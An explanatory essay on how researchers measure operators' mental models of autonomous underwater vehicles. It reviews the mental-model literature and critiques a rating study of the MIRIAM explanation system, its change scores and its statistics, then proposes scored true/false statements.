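# Measuring operators' mental models of autonomous vehicles with ratings before and after an explanation

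## Operators, mental models and why they are hard to measure

An operator supervises an autonomous vehicle or robot, either on board or from a distance, and may have to intervene. The operator's mental model is the set of beliefs they use to understand, explain and predict what the vehicle does. Researchers who study people and robots want to measure those beliefs, mostly to find out whether an explanation from the vehicle's software improves them. A group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh has done this by asking operators of underwater vehicles to rate statements about their own understanding.

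Suppose an operator in a control room on shore is watching a map on a screen. A dot on the map marks an unmanned vehicle, about two metres long, that is surveying the seabed a few kilometres away. Before the survey is finished, the dot begins to circle and its depth reading falls, which means that the vehicle is spiralling upwards. The operator can send a command that aborts the mission and directs the vehicle to its recovery point, or can leave it alone. If nothing is wrong, the operator would lose the rest of the survey needlessly by aborting, but if something is wrong, the operator may lose the vehicle by waiting.

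The scene is illustrative, but its elements are real. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes trials in a Scottish sea loch with an onshore control room, a map display and a command to abort to the recovery point. The acoustic modems had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and a maximum data rate of 13.9 kilobits per second, and underwater links of this kind often drop out. The vehicle's software may also depart from the mission plan to account for currents and each vehicle's capabilities, so a departure is weak evidence of a fault.

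In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) give two harmless reasons for the spiral. The vehicle may be coming up for a GPS fix, since satellite signals do not reach it under water, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. For a while the two look the same on the map. The group's chat program, MIRIAM, answers operators' questions about a mission. In the example dialogue, it first offers both reasons with medium confidence, then gives only the GPS fix when the operator asks again. Without such a program, the operator can rely only on beliefs about the vehicle.

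### What the operator has in mind

In *The Form and Function of Mental Models*, Johnson-Laird (1981) proposed that understanding anything means having a "working model" of it in the mind, as a clock works as a model of the solar system. Such a model, like the clock, can be useful without being wholly accurate. In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) gave a definition closer to an operator's work. They defined mental models as the mechanisms people use to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and present state, and predict its future states. An operator who thinks "it is a survey vehicle, it has come up to correct its position, it will dive again in a few minutes" is describing, explaining and predicting in this sense.

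Rouse and Morris deliberately kept the definition narrow. They warned that if a mental model is everything a person knows, research will only find that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They admitted that their own wording did not fully avoid this problem. Twelve years later, Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, collected definitions that still contradicted each other. Some writers took mental models to be deeply ingrained and fairly stable, while another thought they could change during a single conversation. This disagreement matters for any study that measures a mental model twice in half an hour.

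The Heriot-Watt group divides the operator's understanding into functional understanding, which is knowing what the system does or is doing, and structural understanding, which is knowing how it works inside. In *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots*, Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) credit this division to a 1980 article by Johnson-Laird. His short 1981 paper has a similar contrast, though not the same division, between parts of a mental model that capture the principle behind a thing and parts that merely picture it. For example, someone may imagine a magnet deflecting an electron as it would a ball-bearing, yet have no idea what magnetism is.

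In seminar slides titled *Explainable Autonomy through Natural Language*, Chiyah Garcia (2019) expressed the division as two questions, "What is it doing?" (function) and "How does it work?" (structure), and sorted operators' queries under them. "Why is the vehicle coming to the surface?" goes under function. "Why is the vehicle not going to Area 1?" goes under structure, because the answer must include the rules by which the vehicle chooses its actions. In the spiral scene, an operator with functional understanding knows that the vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix. An operator with structural understanding also knows that the software forbids such fixes on some legs of a mission, and so can tell when a GPS fix cannot be the reason. The two categories overlap, since an operator who hears "It is surfacing to improve the quality of the survey data" learns what the vehicle is doing and a little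 about how it works.

Other researchers use "functional" and "structural" differently. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012), a study of a music recommender, defines a functional model as knowing how to *use* the system and a structural model as knowing in detail how and why it works. By that definition, an operator who can find the abort command has a functional model, even with no idea why the dot is circling. The Heriot-Watt sense suits supervision better, since an operator spends most of a mission watching rather than commanding, but findings about "functional" models in one literature can't be applied to the other without checking which meaning the researchers used.

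### Situation awareness, trust and satisfaction

Questionnaires about explanations often mix the mental model with three other things. One is situation awareness, which means knowing the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings, what that state means, and what will happen next. An operator who reads off the display that the vehicle is at nine metres, rising, and a minute from the surface has good situation awareness but may not know why it is rising. The engineer who wrote the control software has an excellent mental model, but has no situation awareness after time away from the display. The two overlap at functional understanding, because both include knowing what the vehicle is doing right now.

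Trust is a readiness to rely on the vehicle. An operator who does not understand the spiral may still leave it alone because this vehicle has always come back. Satisfaction is a judgement of the explanation, and a person can be satisfied with a clear, short explanation that is wrong.

In *Explainable Autonomy*, an experiment with underwater vehicles, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) used separate statements to measure satisfaction and mental models, and a separate questionnaire for trust. The satisfaction statements included "The system explanations were easy to understand", while the mental-model statements were about whether the explanations increased the person's understanding of how the vehicles work and what they were doing. These two kinds of statement are still similar, since both encourage the operator to approve of the explanation. In a later study, *Explanation Styles for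 Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie showed people videos of robots on an inspection task and measured their mental models, their trust, and also their confidence in their own understanding.

Better understanding does not guarantee better supervision either. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes offered ungrammatical suggestions, which the researchers had planted. One group saw a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it works. The second group understood the system better and found it easier to use, yet handed in letters with more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suspect overtrust. (Their pilot with eight people had pointed the other way: 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the system works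 contained errors, against 22% for the rest.)

Cover letters have little in common with underwater vehicles, but older evidence from industry leans in the same direction. Rouse and Morris reviewed several studies of process control, the running of industrial plant, in which teaching operators the underlying theory did not improve their control of the process and sometimes made it worse. Scores on theory tests did not correlate with performance either. A measured gain in structural understanding therefore does not show that an operator will be any better at deciding when to abort.

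### Norman's six observations

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman described six observations about people's mental models in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), based on watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras, aircraft and other devices. Several of his examples come from people who thought aloud while doing sums on pocket calculators. The six observations apply easily to an operator and a vehicle.

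1. Mental models are incomplete. An operator may know that the vehicle surfaces for GPS fixes and have no belief whatever about what it does when a fix fails.
2. People have a severely limited ability to "run" their models. An operator can know the rules for battery, currents and task order, and still be unable to work out mentally where two vehicles will be in twenty minutes.
3. Mental models are unstable, because people forget details, above all those of a system they have not used for some time. After a winter ashore the operator no longer remembers on which legs the software forbids GPS fixes.
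4. They have no firm boundaries, so similar devices get mixed up. Someone who supervises two makes of vehicle may expect both to surface when they lose contact, when only one of them does.
5. They are "unscientific". People keep up superstitious habits that they know to be unnecessary, since the habits cost little effort. Norman's calculator users pressed the clear button several times over, and one explained that "you never know". An operator might send every command twice, even after the vehicle has acknowledged the first.
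6. They are parsimonious: people will do extra physical work to save themselves mental work, particularly if one simple rule then covers many devices. An operator might bring every vehicle to the surface before changing its task, although some of them accept changes under water, because a single rule for the whole fleet is easier to remember.

Norman also noticed that people are more certain of some beliefs than others, and that they often feel unsure of knowledge that is complete and correct. This makes it hard to interpret operators' answers when they are asked how well they understand, because an operator who understands well but is cautious may give the same modest answer as one who understands little.

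He then drew a distinction that the whole method depends on. For a vehicle *t*, the engineers' accurate description is a conceptual model, C(*t*). The operator's mental model, M(*t*), need not resemble C(*t*) at all. The researcher ends up with C(M(*t*)), a conceptualisation of the operator's mental model. A table of ratings belongs to C(M(*t*)), so the researcher has to justify any inference from the ratings to M(*t*).

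### What Rouse and Morris thought could be known

Researchers infer a person's mental model from what the person does and says, because they cannot observe it directly. Rouse and Morris reviewed the available ways of making this inference in a 1985 report, which appeared as a journal article in 1986.

Researchers have traditionally used experiments to measure mental models. In a study by Kessel and Wickens, people who had learned to control a system by hand were later better at spotting failures in an automatic one than people who had only practised monitoring. The researchers concluded that the two groups had formed different mental models. That may be right, but the result shows little about what either model was like, because a person's perception and reactions also affect the score.

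A second way is to fit an equation that links what a display showed to what people predicted from it, and to infer their mental model from the equation. Several studies did this and concluded that people gave the wrong weight to past states of the system. Rouse and Morris suggested that those people may instead have been attending to other cues on the display, such as how often a line changed direction, and that their models may have been the best possible ones for those cues.

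Researchers can also assume a mental model, calculate the performance it would produce, and adjust it until the calculation matches what people do. But there are infinitely many imperfect models to choose from, so a good match shows that the assumed model predicts performance, not that anyone has that model in mind.

The remaining method is to ask people, either by having them think aloud or through interviews and questionnaires. People can often report what they are thinking about but not how they are thinking. Those who think in pictures have to translate them into words, and air traffic controllers had difficulty doing this with their "picture" of the traffic. Rouse and Morris had also found in their own work that what process control operators said they would do differed from what they did. People may also describe what they expect the questioner to want.

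Rouse and Morris argued that inferring a mental model from behaviour works best where the task leaves a person little choice, and that asking works best where the person handles the model consciously. By those criteria, asking the operator in the control room is defensible, because the operator is free to wait, query or abort and is consciously trying to make sense of the spiral.

Rouse and Morris were pessimistic about the search for a person's "true" mental model. Researchers have mental models of their own, and an engineer may assume that operators think like engineers. Mental models also keep changing, and measuring a model can change it. Rouse and Morris wrote that to measure perfectly what a model is now, "one inevitably intrudes on what the model is becoming", while a less intrusive method leaves more doubt about its present state. They compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle,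 by which no one can measure both the position and the momentum of a particle perfectly, but they called the comparison "totally a conjecture".

Asking operators about their mental models can change those models. An operator who had never thought about whether the vehicle surfaces to correct its position will get the idea from being asked. Doyle and Ford report that psychologists have the same worry, because people may be unaware of what is in their mental models or may make up an answer on the spot. The methods that psychologists think could keep such errors small are slow and expensive, so few researchers use them.

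Rouse and Morris recommended asking whether a measurement helps with design and training, rather than pursuing the true model. The Heriot-Watt group takes a similar approach. In 2020 Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cited both Norman and Rouse and Morris on how hard mental models are to track, but argued that tracking them is possible if the task is sufficiently constrained. The operator first rates statements about their own understanding of the vehicle, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The system then explains what the vehicle is doing and why. The operator rates statements again, and the researcher takes the difference between the two ratings as a sign of how the operator's mental model has changed.

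## The rating study with operators of underwater vehicles

In 2020, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues described this procedure and cited one example, the experiment in their 2018 paper *Explainable Autonomy*. Twenty-one people who worked on software for underwater vehicles watched videos of missions. In each video, an operator asked MIRIAM, the group's chat program, about something the vehicle was doing, and MIRIAM gave an explanation. The participants then rated how much the explanations had helped them. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many reasons an explanation should give, and in how much detail. No participant rated the same statement before and after an explanation, so the experiment does not fit the 2020 description.

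### How MIRIAM explains a vehicle's behaviour

The Heriot-Watt group developed MIRIAM with SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for unmanned vehicles. MIRIAM's chat window sits beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's commercial map display, and the vehicles run on SeeByte's Neptune software. Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues presented an early version in *MIRIAM* (2017). This version could answer typed questions about a vehicle's position, plan, progress and faults, and it sent warnings unprompted. They expected that operators using it would abort fewer missions unnecessarily. It could not yet explain why a vehicle did something, which they left for future work.

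The group added explanations based on an expert's commentary rather than on Neptune's code. The expert watched videos of missions on SeeTrack and gave reasons aloud for what the vehicle was doing, and the group turned these remarks into a decision tree. For a vehicle that is spiralling up, the top layer of the tree holds general reasons, such as a GPS fix. The lower layers hold the details, such as when in the mission the fix takes place and what it is for.

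When an operator asks a "why" question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's status and history, and keeps the reasons that are possible at that moment. It gives each reason a confidence value of high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low (below 40%). The group set these thresholds with the expert. MIRIAM then puts the reasons into fixed sentence templates. As more data arrives from the vehicle, the same question can get a more confident reply. To answer "why not" questions, MIRIAM uses the rules that constrain the vehicle, such as the ban on GPS fixes during some legs.

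The group chose templates because its customers, including the military and energy companies, dislike variation in wording. In the workshop paper *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues add that, according to informal user feedback, phrases such as "It is likely" might lower confidence in the whole reporting system.

This method works with any control software, even a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the expert only has to watch what the vehicle does. The expert also belongs to the same professional group as the operators, so the researchers predicted that the explanations would fit the operators' mental models well. The drawback for measuring mental models is that, in Norman's terms, the decision tree comes from the expert's M(*t*), which may differ from the accurate description C(*t*). If the expert is wrong, operators may learn the mistake and still find the explanation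 helpful. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report no check of the tree against Neptune.

A hand-made tree also goes out of date. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) pointed out that companies keep adding behaviours to their vehicles, so the explanations need continual updating. They still began by interviewing an expert and drawing a decision tree, but then trained a second, surrogate model to predict from five recorded states which of six behaviours the vehicle was carrying out. The surrogate was right about 90% of the time in simulation and 99% in a trial with two surface vehicles on the Charles River in Boston. However, in one of the four moments illustrated in the paper, the program gave a false explanation after the vehicle had started its survey.

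### Soundness and completeness

The 2018 experiment varied the soundness and completeness of explanations. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed these terms from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, another study of a music recommender. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how truthful each part of an explanation is about the system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much of the system the explanation describes. Explaining a simpler model than the one the system uses reduces soundness, and leaving out part of the system's reasoning reduces completeness.

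Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight recommended songs each, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had picked it. One group got explanations high in both properties, another got medium levels of both, and the other two got explanations high in one property and low in the other. The researchers scored each person's mental model using what the person said during the session and wrote in a final questionnaire. They subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

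The people who received the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores, the highest being 8.4, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected such explanations to overload people. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the worst mental models. This pattern comes from groups of only four or five people each, and the researchers presented the work as qualitative.

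The Heriot-Watt group took over the words but changed what they refer to. In its experiment, soundness is how much detail each reason gives, and completeness is how many of the possible reasons an explanation gives. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" has low soundness in this sense, although it is just as true as a longer sentence that says when and why. The change in "completeness" matters more. Kulesza's more complete explanations added further facts about the recommender, whereas MIRIAM's add rival hypotheses about the vehicle, and often only one of them is correct. (In the workshop paper a few months earlier, the group had used "soundness" for something else again, namely giving only those statements in which the system has very high confidence.)

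Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of explanation. They left out a style with little detail and a single reason, because they thought it would omit too much to be useful. The table paraphrases their example dialogue, in which an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up and asks again once it has reached the survey area.

| Style | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
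| Detailed, all reasons (high soundness, high completeness) | A GPS fix at the start of the survey, to improve the data (medium confidence), or a move to the safe depth of 5 metres (medium confidence) | A GPS fix at the start of the survey, to improve the data (high confidence) |
| Detailed, one reason (high soundness, low completeness) | A GPS fix at the start of the survey, to improve the data (medium confidence) | The same reason (high confidence) |
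| Brief, all reasons (low soundness, high completeness) | A GPS fix (medium confidence), or a move to the safe depth (medium confidence) | A GPS fix (high confidence) |

In the one-reason style, MIRIAM gives the reason with the highest confidence and breaks ties using an order that the expert recommended. Here the first reason happens to be right, but an operator who saw only that reason would not know that the vehicle might have been doing something else.

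### The participants, the videos and the statements

All 21 participants worked in software for autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), as operators or as development and software engineers. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues do not report how many were operators. Eighteen were men and three were women, and most were between 25 and 35. Participants had a chance to win one of three £20 vouchers. Seven participants received each style of explanation.

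The best thing about the study is that it recruited operators of underwater vehicles. Operators are scarce, but experimenters who use students or online volunteers have to train them first, and an hour of training may not match the experience of a career. The researchers wanted participants with similar prior knowledge, and they report that levels of expertise were evenly spread across the three styles. The missions were also realistic, since the videos showed a commercial display like those some participants may have used at work. But the participants filled in an online questionnaire and watched someone else question MIRIAM. They could not ask their own questions or abort the mission, and no vehicle was at risk.

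Everyone watched three videos in the same order:

1. The operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling down. MIRIAM first answers with medium confidence, and later confirms the same reason with high confidence.
2. The operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. This time the most likely reason changes between the first answer and the second.
3. The operator asks why the vehicle is not doing "Target0", one of its objectives. MIRIAM answers with the procedure that the vehicle follows in that situation.

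(The paper's list of scenarios has the vehicle spiralling down in the first video, but the example dialogue, which carries the label of the first video, has it spiralling up.)

Before the videos, the participants rated two statements about themselves on the seven-point scale:

- "I have a good understanding of how AUVs work"
- "I have a good understanding of what AUVs can do"

After each video, the operators rated two statements about the explanations. The first was "The system explanations in this video help me to increase my understanding of how ...", and the second ended instead with "of what the AUVs were doing". The researchers intended the first to measure structural understanding and the second to measure functional understanding. They also averaged the two ratings into a general mental-model score.

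Asking separately about what the vehicles were doing and how they work was a good decision, because an explanation can help people understand one and not the other. The ratings give some support to this distinction, since people rated every style of explanation higher for showing what the vehicles were doing than for showing how they work. This is what one would expect from people who build such vehicles for a living but can't see what a particular one is doing.

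After each video, the participants also rated four statements about their satisfaction and one about whether the explanations would be worth reading. They filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

### What the participants answered

Before the explanation, the participants rated their understanding very highly, with a mean of 6.2 for how the vehicles work and 6.3 for what the vehicles can do. The most common answer for how the vehicles work was 7. The table gives the means for the later ratings, with standard deviations in brackets for the mental-model statements.

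| Measure | Detailed, all reasons | Detailed, one reason | Brief, all reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped me understand how AUVs work | 5.05 (1.02) | 4.81 (1.44) | 5.57 (1.66) |
| Helped me understand what the AUVs were doing | 5.57 (1.03) | 5.19 (1.33) | 6.14 (1.11) |
| General mental-model score | 5.31 (0.96) | 5.00 (1.28) | 5.86 (1.23) |
| User satisfaction | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
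| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Brief explanations that gave all the reasons ranked first on every measure except trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reported significant differences between the explanation styles only on the three mental-model measures. They concluded that an explanation should give several possible reasons in few words.

That seems to contradict Kulesza and colleagues, whose participants did best with explanations that were both sound and complete. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues put the difference down to expertise. People who already know how the vehicles work may find the extra detail redundant, or it may frustrate them and add to their mental load during a mission. This is plausible, but they did not measure mental load, and the study included no novices for comparison.

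The contradiction may also come from the measurements. Kulesza and colleagues counted correct and incorrect statements, while the Heriot-Watt group asked people whether the explanations had helped. Kulesza and colleagues also had people rate the benefits and costs of using the explanations, and the less sound but complete ones were rated best, as were brief explanations with all the reasons in the vehicle study. So the two studies agree fairly well about which explanations people like. Only Kulesza and colleagues tested which explanations leave people with more accurate beliefs, so the studies can't disagree about that.

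It is hard to tell from the vehicle study whether the mental-model statements measured anything beyond liking. The three styles ranked in the same order on satisfaction, "worth reading" and both mental-model statements. The order differed only for trust, which was measured with a separate questionnaire that had its own scale.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues also plotted the mean ratings for each video. People who received one detailed reason initially gave low ratings for their understanding of how the vehicles work, but their ratings rose and were the highest of all by the third video. Ratings for the other two explanation styles stayed steady over the first two videos. The researchers suggest that understanding builds over time when explanations give only one reason, so this style might suit less urgent missions.

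The results can be interpreted another way because the videos were always shown in the same order. The third video was the only one with a "why not" question, which MIRIAM answers from the rules that govern the vehicle. A single detailed answer about a rule may be a good way to explain how a vehicle works, regardless of what came before it. The experimenters would have had to vary the order to separate the two interpretations.

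The ratings for what the vehicles were doing rose and fell from video to video. In the second video, MIRIAM's most likely reason changed, which had a bigger effect on the people who had been given only one reason. Those who had seen all the reasons from the start had less cause for surprise. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues remark that the system must have seemed to be "changing its mind" to people who heard one explanation and then a different one, and they think this may also explain the low trust in the one-reason style.

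The second video casts doubt on the idea that these ratings track mental models. By its end, everyone had heard the same high-confidence reason, in more or less detail. A person given the one-reason style could therefore have ended up with a correct belief about the vehicle and still have rated the explanations lower because an earlier one was misleading. That would be a sensible judgement of the explanations, but weak evidence of what the person now believed.

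### Why no change score exists

A change score, the difference between two ratings, is meaningful only if participants answer the same question both times. The participants first rated how well they understood autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) and later rated how much an explanation had helped, so the difference between these ratings does not measure how much their understanding changed.

Subtracting one from the other gives absurd results. With brief explanations and all the reasons, the mean for how the vehicles work was 5.57, and the mean beforehand was 6.2. The "change" is 5.57 − 6.2 = −0.63, as if the experts had lost some of their understanding by watching three short videos, and this is the style that did best. With one detailed reason the figure is 4.81 − 6.2 = −1.39. For the other pair of statements the figures run from −0.16 to −1.11, so every style would appear to have done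 harm. (The prior means are for all 21 people, since Chiyah Garcia and colleagues do not give them separately for each style.)

An engineer who has spent ten years on this control software might rate her knowledge of how AUVs work at 7 before the explanation. MIRIAM then tells her that the vehicle surfaces for a GPS fix before a survey, which she already knew, so she gives the explanation a 3 for increasing her understanding. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives −4, although her mental model hasn't changed. If she had answered 7 out of politeness, the difference would be 0, again with no change in her mental model.

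An explanation can add less to what experts already know, so an expert answering honestly has reason to give a low rating to a statement about increased understanding. The researchers deliberately recruited experts. High ratings from this group might mean that the explanations taught them something about this particular mission, which is quite possible for what the vehicles were doing but less likely for how AUVs work in general. When rating their understanding of how AUVs work, the participants may have been judging whether the explanation was good or whether it would help someone else.

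The second pair of statements is also mismatched in scope. One is about what AUVs can do in general, and the other is about what the AUVs were doing in one mission. A person can be sure of what AUVs can do and still be baffled by what they are doing, like the operator watching the spiral.

Using the same wording both times would have removed these mismatches, but it would have left little room to measure an increase, because the prior means were already 6.2 and 6.3 on a scale with a maximum of 7.

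The later ratings can be used to compare the three styles of explanation. Everyone rated the same statements after the same missions, and the researchers report similar expertise across the styles. A difference in ratings is therefore at least some evidence of a difference between the explanations, though the strength of that evidence depends on the statistics.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

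Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, a sensible choice for ratings because it relies only on their order. Following the procedure in the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with the Kruskal-Wallis Test*, a researcher puts the values from all the groups into one list, ranks them from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks in each group. If the groups do not really differ, their average ranks should be similar. The test statistic for three groups is

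H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₁²/n₁ + R₂²/n₂ + R₃²/n₃) − 3(N + 1)

where N is the total number of values, n₁ to n₃ are the numbers in each group, and R₁ to R₃ are the sums of their ranks. With three groups, a value above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report 9.31 for how the vehicles work, 9.68 for what they were doing, and 17.846 for the general score.

The last figure is suspiciously large. For 21 people in three groups of seven, H is highest when the groups do not overlap at all. One group then has ranks 1 to 7, which add up to 28. The next has ranks 8 to 14, which add up to 77, and the last has ranks 15 to 21, which add up to 126. This gives

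H = 12 / (21 × 22) × (28²/7 + 77²/7 + 126²/7) − 3 × 22
= 12/462 × (112 + 847 + 2,268) − 66
= 83.82 − 66 = 17.82

The reported 17.846 is slightly more than the maximum.

That alone does not prove a mistake, because the calculation assumes that no two people have the same score. Ratings on a seven-point scale usually contain ties, and StatsDirect's *Kruskal-Wallis Test* gives a version of the formula that allows for them. That version equals N − 1 times the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. Its maximum for 21 people is 20, which is reached only if everyone within each group gives the same answer. A value of 17.846 requires 89% of the variation to lie between the groups.

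The other results are very different. The general scores have means of 5.00, 5.31 and 5.86, and standard deviations of about 1, so the ratings overlap heavily. The follow-up comparisons also suggest overlap. When the researchers compared the two detailed styles, the p-value was .02, which missed their threshold of .0167. The same one-tailed test would give a p-value of 1 in 3,432, or about .0003, if two groups of seven did not overlap at all.

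The most likely explanation is that the test treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Each of the 21 participants rated the statements after three videos, which makes 63 ratings. The descriptive figures in the paper's results table also combine the videos, according to a note to the table. With 63 values, the test statistic's maximum rises to 62, and a value of 17.846 means that only 29% of the variation lies between the groups.

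The general score may involve a second duplication. Its statistic is almost as large as the sum of those for the two statements (9.31 + 9.68 = 18.99). The reported standard deviations imply that people answered the two statements much alike, so averaging them should give a statistic not far above either one. Pooling the ratings of both statements into a single set of 126 would roughly double the statistic.

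The Kruskal-Wallis test needs independent values, but three ratings by one person are not independent, because someone who rates the first video generously will probably rate the others generously too. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call treating such measurements as independent inflating the units of analysis. In their example, researchers measure 10 people twice and look for a correlation. With the correct sample size of 10, a correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant, but if the researchers count all 20 measurements as separate, 0.44 is enough.

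How much this overstates the vehicle results depends on how alike each person's three ratings were. If everyone gave the same rating all three times, the 63 ratings would hold no more information than 21, and the correct statistics would be the reported ones multiplied by 20/62. That gives 3.0 for how the vehicles work, 3.1 for what they were doing and 5.8 for the general score, all below 5.99. If each person's ratings were no more alike than ratings from different people, the reported statistics would need no correction. The truth lies between these extremes, since the means changed from video to video, but Chiyah Garcia and colleagues do not print the individual ratings, so readers can't work out the right correction. The researchers could have averaged each person's ratings before the test, or used a mixed-effects model, which Makin and Orban de Xivry recommend for repeated measurements.

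With seven people per group, even a proper test could have detected only a large difference. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that significant effects from small samples tend to be overestimates. The follow-up tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in one chosen direction, yet Chiyah Garcia and colleagues state no prior prediction about which style would do better.

If the tests are accepted as reported, they support the advice to use terse wording better than the advice to give all the reasons. The two styles that gave all the reasons differed only in detail, and the brief one scored significantly higher. The two detailed styles differed only in the number of reasons, and the difference between their scores missed the threshold for significance. Brief explanations with all the reasons did score significantly higher than detailed explanations with one reason, but those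 styles differ in both respects, and the study had no brief style with one reason to separate the two effects. In an earlier version of the abstract, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues wrote that they "corroborate previous research" on the value of giving all the reasons, but by their own threshold, the only comparison that isolates the number of reasons does not corroborate it.

Later researchers have nevertheless taken up the recommendation. Robb and colleagues, who studied lay people, cite the experiment to suggest that expert operators may prefer shorter explanations. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) wrote their expert templates with low soundness and high completeness, and had people choose between these and explanations from language models.

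### The experiment as its authors described it in 2020

Two years after the experiment, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues summarized its results in a short workshop paper. According to the paper, operators rated statements while the vehicles performed tasks, "both before and after" the assistant gave information and an explanation. They wrote that the explanations "marginally improved the mental model of operators", both functionally and structurally.

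In the experiment described in the 2018 paper, participants gave no rating between seeing the vehicle spiral and reading why, which is when an operator's uncertainty would be greatest. No group watched the missions without explanations, so the experiment cannot rule out that people, particularly those who build such vehicles, might have understood the vehicle just as well from the map alone.

In the 2018 study, the mean ratings for all three styles of explanation were above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants agreed on average that the explanations had helped. Calling this favourable opinion a marginal improvement in mental models would require either a comparable measurement from before the explanation or a group that received no explanation.

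In their 2020 summary, the researchers also mention "significant differences in how mental models evolved over time", depending on what MIRIAM told people and how. In 2018 they had described these changes from their graph and reported no test of them. Their significance tests compared the three styles across all the videos combined, and in the discussion they called for further work on how mental models build up over longer missions. This experiment is their evidence for the 2020 argument that a constrained task makes it possible to track mental models.

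## Statements that can be right or wrong

The participants in the 2018 experiment rated their own understanding and the helpfulness of the explanations, and researchers could not mark those ratings right or wrong. Researchers can instead ask operators to use the same 1-to-7 scale to rate their agreement with statements about the vehicle, such as "The vehicle is coming up because its battery is low". Which end of the scale is correct then depends on the facts of the mission. If the vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix, an operator who agrees with the statement has a false belief, even if they feel they understand the vehicle well.

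### Writing the statements

Before writing the statements, the researcher has to establish why the vehicle did what it did. The explanation operators will read can't serve as the evidence. MIRIAM's reasons come from an expert's commentary, and a researcher who took the right answers from the same commentary would give operators credit for learning the expert's mistakes. The control software's record of which behaviour it was carrying out is better evidence. The researcher can also rerun the mission in simulation with one thing changed. For example, if the vehicle still spirals up with GPS fixes switched off, it was not coming up for a fix.

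The false statements should express beliefs that operators hold. The researcher can collect these by interviewing operators or having them think aloud while they watch a mission. A competent person might wrongly believe that the battery is low, but nobody believes that a diver is towing the vehicle, so everyone would get a point for rejecting that statement.

Each statement should make one claim about one moment. "The vehicle has lost its position and is aborting the mission" is hard to rate for an operator who believes only the first half. The wording should also not push operators towards an answer. "The vehicle is coming up for a GPS fix, as it normally does before a survey" sounds like information rather than a question. Even a neutral statement can put an idea into an operator's head, and Rouse and Morris feared that all such measurement could do this. Writing all the possible causes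 in the same form and at the same length at least keeps the true one from standing out.

A pilot test with a few operators who will not take part in the main study shows whether people read the statements as the researcher meant them. It also shows which statements everyone gets right before any explanation, leaving no room for improvement. Engineers who know the control software should rate the statements too. If they disagree about a statement, its wording is unclear or the researcher's answer is wrong.

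Operators also need a "don't know" option separate from the scale, because they may choose a 4 either when they have no idea or when the evidence is evenly balanced. When MIRIAM offers a GPS fix and a move to the safe depth as possible explanations, both with medium confidence, a 4 for each is a well-informed answer. An operator who is weighing those two possibilities may act very differently from one who has no idea.

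### Scoring agreement

On a scale from 1 to 7, the score for a true statement is

(rating − 4) / 3

and the score for a false statement is the same with the sign reversed. A 7 for a true statement gives 1, a 7 for a false one gives −1, and a 4 gives 0 either way. The operator's overall score is the average over all the statements. "Don't know" can count as 0, provided the researcher also reports how often people chose it. Leaving those answers out of the average would give a perfect score to someone who rated a single statement correctly and knew nothing else.

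In this invented example, a vehicle is spiralling up for a GPS fix before its survey and will dive again on its own. An operator rates four statements before and after an explanation. The last column shows the ratings of a person who answers 6 to every statement. Each rating's score is in brackets.

| Statement | Right answer | Before | After | Always 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The vehicle is coming up to get a GPS fix. | True | 5 (0.33) | 7 (1) | 6 (0.67) |
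| The vehicle is coming up because its battery is low. | False | 5 (−0.33) | 2 (0.67) | 6 (−0.67) |
| The vehicle has abandoned its survey. | False | 4 (0) | 2 (0.67) | 6 (−0.67) |
| The vehicle will dive again without a command. | True | 4 (0) | 4 (0) | 6 (0.67) |
| **Average** | | **0** | **0.58** | **0** |

The separate ratings are more useful than their average because they show that this operator now knows why the vehicle is surfacing but still has no view on whether it will dive again by itself. That matters a good deal when the operator can send an abort command. The four statements also overlap, so anyone who accepts that the vehicle is surfacing for a GPS fix will probably reject the battery explanation without having learned anything about batteries.

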